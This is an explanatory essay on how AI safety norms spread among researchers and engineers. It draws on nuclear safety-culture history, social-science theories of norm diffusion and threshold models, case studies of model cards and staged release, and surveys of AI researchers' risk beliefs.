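# How safety norms spread among AI researchers and engineers, beyond formal compliance

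## What is a safety culture, and how could one tell that a community has acquired it?

Safety acculturation is the process by which people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) come to see safe practice as part of being a competent colleague, and not only as following rules. Older trades offer examples of the result. An electrician who switches off the current before opening a fuse box is obeying a regulation, but would do the same alone in an empty house, and would think less of a workmate who didn't. AI is a younger trade. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), new technologies have often needed decades to develop settled safety norms, and those norms have often met resistance even afterwards.

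It is hard to tell whether AI researchers and engineers are acquiring these habits, because habits are harder to inspect than rules. The nuclear experts who popularized the term "safety culture" had the same difficulty.

### Chernobyl and the origin of the term

On 26 April 1986, a test destroyed a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. Four months later, Soviet scientists explained the accident to foreign experts in Vienna. They blamed the operators, who they said had committed an unlikely series of rule violations. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), found this plausible and did not look for other explanations. Its summary report that September introduced the phrase "safety culture" but left its meaning open.

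Five years later, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined the term as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues get the attention they deserve, ahead of everything else. The panel wrote that good practices were necessary but not enough if people applied them mechanically. It also predicted that the industry would say "But this is what we do already" in response to its description.

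By then new information was changing the panel's view of the accident. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) still called critical actions by the operators ill judged, but it moved much of the blame to the reactor's design and to the regulators. Some of the supposed violations had broken no rule. Staff at another plant had discovered a dangerous fault in the control rods in 1983, and nobody had corrected it. A Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA printed as an annex, cited psychologists who had compared Chernobyl's personnel with those of other plants and found them no better or worse. Soviet regulations had contained many of the right requirements, but nobody had enforced them. The panel concluded that the accident resulted from a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, including its designers and regulators.

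The sociologist Susan Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, found the term "safety culture" in the press more than a year before Chernobyl, although the panel believed that it had coined it. The term has been useful for placing blame elsewhere for as long as it has been in circulation. After the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, a spokesman for American chemical manufacturers pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later, a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident, and inspectors there cited hundreds of long-standing, wilful violations.

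### The vocabulary

A **norm** is a shared expectation about how members of a group should act, which the group upholds through approval and disapproval. For example, machine-learning engineers expect one another not to test a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) on the data they trained it on. No law forbids this, but colleagues stop trusting the results of anyone who does it.

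A **formal compliance regime** consists of written requirements, someone who checks whether they are met, and a penalty for breaking them. A state, a company or a conference can set one up. For example, a conference runs a small one if it rejects every paper submitted without a completed ethics checklist.

From here on, **safety culture** means the shared beliefs and habits that determine how much weight an organisation or field gives safety in practice. The IAEA's definition describes only good safety cultures, but this one also covers weak ones, such as that of a product team that puts a worrying test result on a list of things to fix some day instead of postponing the launch.

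**Acculturation**, one of several routes by which norms spread, means taking on the behaviour of a group one belongs to, or wants to belong to, because of social pressure rather than argument or material reward. For example, a new engineer sees senior colleagues write up every odd thing a model does, and starts doing the same before anyone has explained why. **Internalisation** has happened when a person holds the norm as their own and follows it even when nobody is watching. The engineer has internalised this norm if they still write up oddities when working alone on a weekend project.

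**Decoupling** means adopting a rule on paper while daily work goes on as before. An example comes from *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), which drew on interviews with AI practitioners. One consultant complained that some organisations carry out hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, mainly to placate their newer recruits, with no lasting plan for managing risk. One person's complaint doesn't show how common this is.

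### The communities

Anyone may train and publish an AI model without a licence or an exam, whereas a doctor must qualify before treating patients and can lose the right to practise. The law regulates some uses of AI, such as software in medical devices, and some of the largest developers, but it does not decide who may work in the field. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, remarks that nobody talks about "responsible civil engineering" or "trustworthy medicine". Those fields have institutions and cultures that make safety measures enforceable and normal. Safety in AI depends much more on employers, reviewers, funders and peers, who differ from one community to the next.

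| Community | Employers | What brings rewards | Rules that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | Universities, often on public grants | Publications and citations | Conference requirements; ethics boards, mainly for research on human subjects |
| Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models | A small number of firms | Stronger models, product launches, revenue | Their own safety frameworks (published policies on dangerous capabilities); laws aimed at large developers |
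| Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run | Companies, non-profits, universities, sometimes nobody | Downloads and reputation | Terms of the hosting sites; some general AI law; almost no control over use after release |
| Engineers who deploy AI in products | Firms in every line of business | A working product, on time | Company policy and the law of the sector |
| The AI safety field | Non-profits, universities, government institutes, safety teams in AI companies | The esteem of peers and funders | Mostly those of the host institution |

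People move between these groups and often belong to two at once, as a safety researcher at a frontier company does, but a norm can still be strong in one group and unknown in another. Engineers who deploy AI are often short of time. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied hazard analysis to AI products and described how a safety filter could be badly designed even though nobody opposed safety, because the analyst who should have reviewed the dataset did not have time before launch. The paper adds that the method can help to build a safety culture, but that a company will adopt it only if it already values safety enough to pay for it.

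### Three levels of evidence

Attitudes can't be seen, so the IAEA's panel looked for outward signs of them. A National Academies report on aviation safety describes how the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein divided culture into visible artifacts, professed beliefs and shared assumptions. *Nuclear Safety Culture*, from nuclearsafety.info, quotes his advice to look for places where an organisation's conduct contradicts its declared values, and then to find out what is driving the conduct.

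A simpler test is enough for communities as scattered as those in AI. It uses three kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest: what people write, what they say they believe, and what they do when no one can enforce safety norms.

Before releasing a new model, a company may test it for dangerous abilities, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The written evidence might be the company's safety framework, which promises such tests, and a report of the results. These documents show that the company saw some advantage in publishing them. They can also give an employee something to point to when a manager wants to skip a step. But promises are easy to write, and IAEA guidance on assessing safety culture warns that even comprehensive checks of equipment, documentation and procedures would not necessarily reveal how strong the culture is.

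Next, suppose that the company's engineers answer a confidential survey, and nearly all of them say that no model should be released untested. This is better evidence, because an anonymous engineer has less reason than a press office to please customers or regulators. But it is still only evidence of attitudes. People flatter themselves in surveys, and even engineers who sincerely believe in testing may skip it when a deadline is close.

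Suppose the tests are half finished on the eve of a launch. A competitor has just released its own model, no law requires the remaining tests, and no outsider would learn that the company had dropped them. Does the team finish them, and does the company hold the model back if the results are bad? Kroll and colleagues ask what use a voluntary test is if leaders routinely ship products that fail it. In 1991, the IAEA similarly asked whether staff at nuclear plants follow procedures strictly even when quicker methods are available. An open-model developer that has published no policy but tests anyway would also count at this level.

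Such conduct is strong evidence, but not proof, that people have internalised a safety norm. A company may test because it fears lawsuits or bad press, and an engineer may test to keep colleagues' respect. What people do unobserved is also seldom recorded. It comes to light through accident inquiries and leaked messages, or when a requirement lapses and one can see whether the practice continues. A lapsed requirement is the most informative case, because the rule is gone and only habit is left to explain what people do.

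*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI might have to provide evidence of their safety culture or score well on independent assessments, following the nuclear industry's model. Its list of things to assess includes leaders' commitment, training, staff attitudes, systems for reporting risk and the resources given to safety. An assessor could cover much of that list with documents and interviews, which are the two weaker kinds of evidence. Budgets and staffing are closer to evidence of conduct because they cost money.

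### Silbey's objection: culture is not software

Proposals of that kind assume that an organisation can measure its culture and then improve it. Silbey disputes this. She counted more than 2,250 articles that mentioned safety culture between 2000 and 2007, against 570 in the decade before, and sorted the literature by how it conceived of culture. Some writers treat culture as an attitude in people's heads that causes safe or unsafe behaviour. Others treat it as a design, in which the right training, back-ups and chains of decision produce reliability. Silbey sides with a smaller group of sociologists who think that culture emerges from everything people do together, including their quarrels, and that nobody can engineer its consequences. Kroll and colleagues restate her warning by saying that engineers treat culture like an operating system to be installed.

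Her evidence against the design view includes the political scientist Scott Sagan's study of declassified archives on American nuclear weapons. The armed forces had discipline, training and layers of back-up, yet Sagan found repeated near misses. One arose from a back-up measure. Bombers flew armed so that the country could always retaliate, and in 1968 one of them crashed in Greenland with four nuclear bombs aboard. Rivalry between the services kept people from sharing what had gone wrong.

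Silbey challenges the attitude view with the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. BP had judged its safety by individual injury rates, and because those were improving, it believed it was also controlling the risk of a major accident. After the explosion, BP named worker fatigue as a root cause, but an independent panel traced the fatigue to management, which relied on routine overtime instead of hiring. Silbey's main complaint is that people who talk about culture tend to focus on the attitudes of those with the least authority and overlook power and conflicting interests. Junior staff often know where the danger is but cannot get their superiors to believe them.

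Silbey also ties the phrase's popularity to the retreat of regulation since the 1980s. This part of her argument is weaker, because her counts of articles show two trends moving together and she claims only an affinity between them.

Her main objection still leaves room for managers to act. Large technology companies keep their services running through site reliability engineering, a discipline that Kroll and colleagues describe. Its central tool is the error budget, a limit on how much a service may fail. A company can delay new features once a service exceeds that limit. Leaders can overrule the limit, but the discipline deliberately makes this difficult. A company can set up an error budget in an afternoon, but it can't instill the willingness to honour the limit that way. The yardstick therefore gives most weight to how people act under pressure, such as when honouring the limit would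 mean delaying a launch.

### Why AI is a hard case

David Manheim argues in *Safety culture for AI is important* that audits and standards turn into box-ticking where people don't care about safety, as when carmakers cheated on emissions tests. But the conditions that helped other industries build a safety culture are mostly missing in AI.

Safety cultures usually rest on agreement about what the dangers are, which AI researchers and engineers do not have. CASMI's *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence* reports on a January 2023 workshop of AI researchers, lawyers and safety engineers from other fields. The first challenge participants identified was defining what "safe" means for an AI system. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* summarises a review of published research that found a wide range of concerns, with only a very small fraction of papers dealing explicitly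 with human extinction.

People also take a danger more seriously when they live with it. A pilot who skips a check may die in a crash. According to Manheim, most AI risks are rare or lie in the future, and they fall on people other than those who cause them. Such risks are poorly suited to the checklists and drills that other industries use to keep safety in mind every day.

The AI field also inherited habits that work against a safety culture. Universities gave it a norm of openness but little practice in asking what harm research might do, and start-ups gave it "move fast and break things". Established cultures are hard to change. Manheim adds that AI companies do not put safety before profit the way airlines and hospitals do, and do not hire for an interest in safety culture, so even managers who wanted one would have too few staff who shared that aim. These last claims are Manheim's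 judgement, not survey findings.

Kroll and colleagues argue against treating AI as exceptional. Their main example is site reliability engineering, in which software companies learned to delay launches for the sake of reliability, despite their haste. But an outage is visible at once, and the company that caused it loses money and customers. The same methods have a fair chance of working for AI failures of that kind, such as a product giving customers wrong answers. If a model helps a stranger build a weapon a year after its release, the engineers who trained it get no such feedback, and Manheim's argument holds.

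In place of daily exposure to danger, Manheim suggests deliberately looking for it through structured risk analysis and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws. Audits work best in companies that already care about safety, but in the near term they could at least make it common knowledge which companies do not.

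## How do norms spread when nobody enforces them?

Most safety practices that AI developers could adopt are not required by law, so they will spread only if people pick them up from one another. Social scientists have studied this kind of spread for decades, in settings from treaty negotiations to riots. Their work helps explain why some practices catch on and others don't, and why people often copy only the outward form of a practice.

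### Coercion, persuasion and acculturation

*How to Influence States* (Jinks and Goodman, 2004) distinguishes three mechanisms by which international law can change the behaviour of governments that abuse human rights. Coercion uses material rewards and punishments. Persuasion convinces people that a practice is right or sensible. Acculturation relies on the wish to fit in with a group.

A university lab might start testing its models for dangerous abilities before publishing them because a funder has threatened to withdraw its grant otherwise, which is coercion. It might also do so through persuasion, if a colleague has shown its members good evidence that such models can help criminals and they now agree. The lab is acculturating if it runs the tests because every lab its members admire does, and a paper without them has begun to look amateurish. In that case, its members may never have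 asked themselves whether the tests do any good.

*International Law and State Socialization* (Goodman and Jinks, 2005) describes the pressures behind acculturation. People want to avoid losing standing with others, and they feel uncomfortable when their conduct clashes with what they profess. They are more likely to conform when the group matters more to them, when it is larger, and when they have more contact with it.

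The mechanisms differ in how long their effects last. A lab that tests only to get a grant has no reason to continue once the grant ends, while a lab that has accepted an argument for testing should continue for as long as it believes the argument. Goodman and Jinks think that coercion and persuasion can both work faster than acculturation, but that neither sustains a change for long without some acculturation as well. People absorb habits from their group slowly, but those habits tend to last because the group maintains them without anyone having to pay or argue.

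Acculturation's strength and weakness both come from people adopting a norm without weighing the reasons for it. They have not necessarily accepted the norm, so they may conform in public and do as they like in private. Goodman and Jinks call this incomplete internalisation and treat it as a sign of acculturation. If a government signs a human rights treaty but keeps mistreating prisoners, persuasion is a poor explanation for the signature. But coercion can produce the same pattern, so researchers also have to rule out threats and payments before attributing conformity to social pressure.

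### The critics, and what carries over to AI

Both sides of the debate drew on Brian Simpson's archival study of Britain and the Genocide Convention. When the United Nations was about to adopt the treaty in 1948, many British officials thought it unnecessary, since genocide was already a crime under international law. They came close to voting against it, but Britain's representative warned the Foreign Secretary that the country would find itself in a minority with the Slav states and South Africa. Britain voted in favour but did not ratify the treaty until 1970. Goodman and Jinks see this as acculturation, because the officials cared more about which countries Britain sided with than about the merits of the text.

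Alvarez (2005), in *Do States Socialize?*, disagreed, pointing out that people socialise, not states, and that the theory explained little about which people were involved. In London, the Foreign Office and the Home Office had fought over ratification for years while one member of Parliament kept pressing for it. The officials would not have seen themselves as imitators. They argued about extradition requests and the burden of drafting new laws, which looks a lot like weighing the treaty's disadvantages. Alvarez's most damaging point was that such a theory may explain why governments sign treaties but not why any of them would then stop torture. The other critic, Harold Koh, argued that acculturation was an intermediate stage between coercion and persuasion.

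Goodman and Jinks conceded that only individuals are socialised and that case studies would have to show which individuals and how. But they did not accept that acculturation is always second best. A person can adopt a norm completely without ever examining it, as most of us did with table manners.

Goodman and Jinks also argued that shallow adoption can deepen. A signed treaty gives campaigners inside the country something to cite. Audiences start to expect the promised behaviour, and officials may adjust their beliefs to match what they keep professing. The first governments to sign earn some credit, but once observers have watched signatories carry on as before, a signature earns little, and a government that wants the same credit has to pass laws or show results. Goodman and Jinks cited one study in which insincere ratifications did eventually improve conditions, although they had doubts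 about how it measured abuses. They thought building a global human rights culture might reasonably take another twenty to forty years, which may be more time than AI safety has.

The theory fits AI researchers better than governments in one respect, since researchers are individuals and Alvarez's complaint doesn't apply to them. It does apply to companies, so when a company adopts a safety practice, we have to ask which team wanted it and who could have overruled that team. Coercion is also easier in AI than between states, because a company can be sued or lose customers, and a researcher can lose a grant. An outsider who sees an AI company adopt a new practice therefore has more rival explanations to rule out, especially when the practice is a safety framework.

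### What people keep doing when nobody is watching

The psychologist Herbert Kelman had studied the same problem in individuals half a century earlier, and he looks back on that research in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006). In his doctoral experiment, seventh-grade pupils heard a talk about comic books that contradicted their opinions, then wrote essays giving their views. One group was strongly encouraged to agree with the speaker, partly through an attractive and certain reward, while another had much more freedom. The pupils under pressure wrote the essays that agreed most with the speaker, but questionnaires before and after showed that the freer group had changed its opinions more.

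Kelman later concluded that two categories, public conformity and private acceptance, were too few, and distinguished three processes by which people accept influence. In **compliance**, they accept it to get a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In **identification**, they accept it to maintain a relationship that is part of how they see themselves, such as being a member of a respected team. In **internalisation**, they accept it because the behaviour fits their values.

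Behaviour based on compliance appears only when the person with power can observe it. Behaviour based on identification needs no observer, but appears only while people have the relationship in mind. Internalised behaviour appears whenever the values behind it are relevant, although other values or a difficult situation can still override it.

In an experiment published in 1958, Kelman had Black first-year college students listen to recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. Depending on the recording, the speaker came across as powerful, attractive, credible or, for a control group, none of these. The students then filled in one questionnaire that the speaker would be able to see, one that he would not see but that they answered after being reminded of him, and one that he would not see and that came with no reminder. The powerful speaker's influence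 showed only when he could see the answers, the attractive speaker's only when the students had him in mind, and the credible speaker's on all three questionnaires.

In another experiment, Kelman used recordings to promote a new programme of science teaching. Listeners to one recording heard that groups they liked supported the programme and groups they disliked opposed it, while listeners to another heard how it served a value they held. The second recording produced opinions that depended less on reminders of the speaker and that listeners applied more readily to other issues.

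These were students' opinions after a single recording, not engineers' conduct over several years, and Kelman writes that he never carried out all the experiments he had planned. Still, his scheme suggests a useful test. An engineer who writes up a model's oddities even when working alone is doing more than complying, but may still be identifying with colleagues. If the engineer moves to a firm where nobody else does this and soon stops, the habit depended on the old colleagues. If the habit continues, the engineer has probably internalised it. Job changes are common in AI, so they offer evidence that surveys cannot.

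### Why organisations grow alike

In the early 1980s, the sociologist Walter Powell noticed colourfully dressed students going into the bathrooms before job interviews and coming out in muted business clothes. According to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, this was one of the observations behind his work with Paul DiMaggio on why organisations become so similar. DiMaggio and Powell argue in *The iron cage revisited* (2000, a reprint of their 1983 article) that once a set of organisations forms a recognisable field, their separate attempts to change make them more alike.

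DiMaggio and Powell give three reasons why organisations come to share practices, according to AcaWiki's summary of *The iron cage revisited*. Organisations face pressure from bodies they depend on, such as a government or a large business partner. They also imitate organisations that seem more legitimate or successful, sometimes because consultants or new employees bring the practices with them. Professions give people similar training, so they approach problems in similar ways wherever they work. A practice can spread in any of these ways without being a good one. DiMaggio and Powell did not test their hypotheses in the article, so it offers a way to classify explanations but no evidence for them.

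The three schemes line up fairly well, although their authors were explaining different things.

| What moves people | Goodman and Jinks | Kelman | DiMaggio and Powell | When the behaviour is likely to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and punishment | Coercion | Compliance | Pressure from bodies one depends on | When nobody checks or pays |
| Belonging and standing | Acculturation | Identification, and the part of compliance that seeks approval | Imitation, and much of professional training | When the group changes its habits or stops mattering |
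| Conviction | Persuasion | Internalisation | Professional training, where it convinces | When the person's values or beliefs change |

The three schemes differ most in how they classify the wish for approval. Kelman counts it as compliance, alongside the wish for money, and expects the behavior it motivates to stop when nobody is looking. Goodman and Jinks treat approval as social pressure and therefore as part of acculturation. Professional training is also hard to classify, because a good course gives students reasons for the norms and shows them how people in the trade behave. But all three schemes separate what people do because someone controls their rewards from what they do because of who they are or want to be.

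Imitation makes decoupling, a gap between stated policy and actual practice, more likely because organisations can copy only what they can see. An AI company can read a competitor's published safety policy in an hour, but it cannot see the arguments behind it or how often the competitor's managers have accepted a delay because of it. If the company wants to look responsible, it can publish a similar document, and outsiders will have trouble telling the two companies apart. Someone who has not thought about the reasons for a practice also cannot know which parts of it matter, and may drop the important ones first because they are the most burdensome. Goodman and Jinks describe governments that similarly bring their constitutions and treaties into line with world opinion but follow their own preferences where outsiders seldom look.

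### How one person can decide the outcome

None of these theories predicts how many people will end up following a norm. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, built a simple model to do this. It applies when people choose between two options whose benefits or drawbacks depend on how many others have chosen each. A person's **threshold** is the number of others who must act before that person does.

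His example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will start alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have joined.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the person who starts the riot still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. The replacement raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, but it reduces the number of rioters from 100 to 1.

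In Granovetter's notation, *r*(*t*) is the share of the crowd that has joined by step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or less. Those who have joined at the next step are exactly those whose thresholds the current number meets:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, that is, when everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the condition for everyone to join: for every number *L* from 0 to 99, more than *L* people must have a threshold of *L* or less. The altered crowd fails at *L* = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less and the condition requires at least two.

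The effect also appears in less artificial crowds. Granovetter gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people at most rioted until the standard deviation of the thresholds passed roughly 12.2, when the number jumped to nearly 100. He then imagined drawing crowds at random from a city whose thresholds were spread evenly. Just over half of the crowds would produce one rioter or none, because by chance they would lack either someone to start the riot or someone to join first.

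Granovetter concluded that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Two research communities could care about safety almost equally, yet everyone in one might publish safety tests and no one in the other. In Granovetter's example of a riot, the last person joined only because 99 others had, so a practice that everyone follows may have few real believers. Macy and Evtushenko describe the opposite case, a group in which everyone is eager to act but nobody starts, because each member has a threshold of 1 and so waits for one other person to go first.

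In Granovetter's model, people always act exactly when their threshold is reached. When Macy and Evtushenko gave each person a small chance of acting too early or too late, most of the unpredictability disappeared, because someone would eventually act early and fill the gap. This effect was stronger in larger groups, so a single missing person should matter less among thousands of academic researchers than among the handful of frontier AI companies. Even with this randomness, the process can still stall well short of what most people would like.

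A person's threshold also depends on how hard it is to take part. Making a practice easier lowers many people's thresholds at once, and a practice that is useful even to a lone adopter can start before others join. This helps explain why two safety practices that AI developers proposed in the same year had such different outcomes.

### Model cards: a practice that spread

A **model card** is a short document that describes an AI model, its intended uses and its limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, when Mitchell was at Google. Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models, later adopted it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) connects the adoption to a move by members of the original team from Google to Hugging Face, one of the routes that DiMaggio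 and Powell described.

Hugging Face supplied a template for the model card and made the card a text file that sits alongside the model. The card provides much of what visitors see on the model's page, so a missing card is obvious. Writing one takes little effort. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed about 1.25 million cards and found that half had 238 words or fewer. A card can also benefit its author, because people are more likely to use a model if they can tell what it does and how to run it.

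The practice was less visible outside that site. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) searched for cards on models that companies offered as online services and ended up with 28.

Model cards have become common on Hugging Face. When *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,000 of them, fewer than half of the models on the site had one. By August 2025 the share was 67%, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Chae and colleagues found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026.

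The sections on risk, which are an optional part of the standard template, have lagged far behind. The broadest recent study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), ran a documentation tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The resulting records contained little about limitations or responsible use. The tool may have caused some of these gaps, since it could miss warnings that authors put in unexpected places.

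Most model cards for popular models contain something on safety. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields in 75% of the 500 cards they studied. The newest count, *Learning From the Best* (November 2026), found sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. The sample is tiny, and a card that only described the model's intended use would count. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 cards of many kinds and found some mention of safety evaluation in about 65%, whereas more than 90% described the model's architecture and test scores.

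A filled-in section can still contain very little information. Chae and colleagues often found general disclaimers, such as that a model may generate harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested the model or under what conditions its safeguards failed. Such a disclaimer could appear unchanged on any other model's card. *AI Transparency Atlas* likewise found that authors frequently mentioned safety and bias but rarely described them in depth.

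*What's documented in AI?* reports that limitations sections, when filled in, tended to be fairly long, averaging 161 words among the top 1,000 model cards. But for most sections, the share of cards that filled them in was falling over time. The decline would fit a pattern in which early adopters believed in the idea and later ones copied the form. It could also mean that more hobbyists were uploading small variants of existing models and had little to report.

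Chae and colleagues found the best evidence that norms are involved, and not just demand from users. How much a card said about safety and governance had essentially no relation to how often people downloaded the model, and depended much more on who had made it. Cards from the same developer resembled one another, and those from Meta and Google used many more safety terms than those for Qwen, the models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Employees seem to follow their own company's customs, or perhaps simply reuse its last card. Either way, the norm of having a card reached nearly everyone, but each developer has its own norm about what to disclose.

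The law is starting to complicate such comparisons. The European Union and California now require developers of the largest models to disclose safety risks, so a thorough model card for one of those models may reflect legal advice. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) reviews earlier research on Hugging Face and concludes that much of the information the European law requires is missing or incomplete there. But for most models on the site, describing risks thoroughly is still voluntary.

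### Staged release: a practice that stalled

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. Researchers at the time normally published a new model all at once, but OpenAI at first released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It feared that people would use the larger versions to fake news stories, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, then one with 774 million, and finally, nine months after the announcement, the full model with 1.5 billion.

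OpenAI called this **staged release**. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the experiment, explains that the company used the time to study the model and work with outside partners. OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse, which was one of its reasons for continuing the release. That result gave other developers little reason to copy the delay, since nobody could show that it had prevented harm.

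Others besides OpenAI promoted the idea. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who would get early access to a model. Developers usually make that choice themselves, and auditors may worry about losing access if they publish embarrassing results. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes technology companies and research groups, addressed the broader question of how to publish risky research. Its 2021 white paper made six recommendations for anticipating harm. According to the Partnership on AI's *Safety Critical AI*, an editorial in *Nature Machine Intelligence* endorsed the recommendations, and Meta cited the white paper when it released its language model OPT-175B. The citation doesn't show whether the white paper changed what Meta did.

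Despite this support, releasing models in stages did not become general practice. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on model cards, because nobody seems to have counted staged releases in a comparable way. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) still described the method as a tactic that some people recommended, and noted that it had no standard timetable.

Staging a release has far greater drawbacks for a developer than writing a model card. While the developer withholds the full model, outside researchers cannot properly evaluate it, useful applications are delayed, and competitors can publish. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises a case study of GPT-2 in which a doctor at Imperial College London needed only 24 hours to adapt the released model to write scientific abstracts. He could have done so months earlier if OpenAI had published everything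 at once.

Staged release also had nothing like the card's template or its ready-made place on a website. Each developer had to decide how long to wait, what to study in the meantime and how to keep the model from leaking. In 2022, Stability AI tried a version of this approach with its image generator Stable Diffusion, which it first offered only through a hosted service. Twelve days later, someone leaked the model's weights, the file of parameters that lets anyone run it.

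The most important difference may be that a model card helps its readers even if no other model has one, while withholding a model protects the public only if everyone else who can build a similar one also waits. Even a developer who thinks staged release is a good idea therefore has reason not to adopt it until its rivals commit to it, which in Granovetter's terms is a high threshold. *Pretrained AI Models* (2019) describes one early follower, a student who reportedly reproduced GPT-2 using computing power that Google had provided. He decided not to release his copy, partly because he wanted to help set a norm for future models. But he could as easily have published it, and OpenAI's months of caution would then have achieved very little.

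## What do AI researchers believe about safety, and do they act on it?

How a community behaves is a poor guide to what its members believe, so several teams have asked AI researchers directly what they think about safety. Their results seem to conflict. In a 2023 survey, the typical respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. In a 2024 survey, only 3% said their main worry was existential risk, the danger that AI wipes out humanity or does comparably irreversible harm.

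The first figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), and the second from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at University College London. Two smaller surveys help to explain the gap. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) recorded what researchers thought in 2019, before ChatGPT. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigated why they disagree.

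| Survey | When people answered | Whom the authors invited | Replies | A question on safety, and the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | Authors from two leading machine-learning conferences | 524 (17%) | Should AI safety have more priority than today? 68% said yes |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Authors from five leading conferences and a journal | 2,778 (15%) | Should society give AI safety research more priority? 70% said yes |
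| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI papers on a site for unreviewed manuscripts | 4,260 analysed | What one thing worries you most about AI? 3% named existential risk |
| Field | Published in 2025 | Mostly authors from one leading conference, plus doctoral students and safety researchers | 111 (about 10%) | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? 77% agreed |

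O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that includes everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4.3% of the 99,516 people they invited.

### A chief worry is not a probability

Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. When they asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI, the median was 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues let people write down their biggest worry, then sorted 3,718 answers into about fifty categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses.

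The same person could easily give both answers. Someone who sees a one-in-twenty chance of extinction some day may still worry more about fake videos, which are already here. Grace's respondents seemed to think this way. She and her colleagues listed eleven troubling scenarios, and 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. Disinformation was also among the top three in O'Donovan and colleagues' list of possible harms.

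The London team also found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. People can expect a good outcome and still fear a terrible one. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought that AI able to outperform humans at every task would more likely be good than bad for humanity, but nearly half of them also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which about 41% saw both high risks and high benefits.

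The 3% figure also depends on how the coders drew their categories, because it covers only existential risk. They counted worries about "alignment and control" (whether AI will do what people want) separately, at 4.0%, and unspecified worries about safety at 1.6%. Together the three categories make up at most 9%, since some answers may have been counted in more than one. Malicious use, the largest category, also overlaps with safety, since a company that tests whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon calls that safety work. So the share of researchers whose chief worry is safety in this wider sense is probably well above 3%.

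### What people mean when they want more safety

Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Few engineers would object to these goals. In their survey, 68% of respondents favoured giving safety more priority, well above the 47% in a similar survey from 2016. Zhang and colleagues warned that their new definition might partly explain the increase. The 2016 survey had described safety research as mainly aimed at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its abilities, and had mentioned long-term existential risks as an example.

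Grace and colleagues returned to the 2016 wording and still got 70%. They also gave some respondents a version that included research on biased AI systems among the examples, but the change made no detectable difference. Wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain the growth in support since 2016. Most of that growth had happened by 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation.

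Researchers can want society to do more safety research without wanting to do it themselves. Grace and colleagues described the alignment problem to their respondents as the danger that an advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. More than half called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

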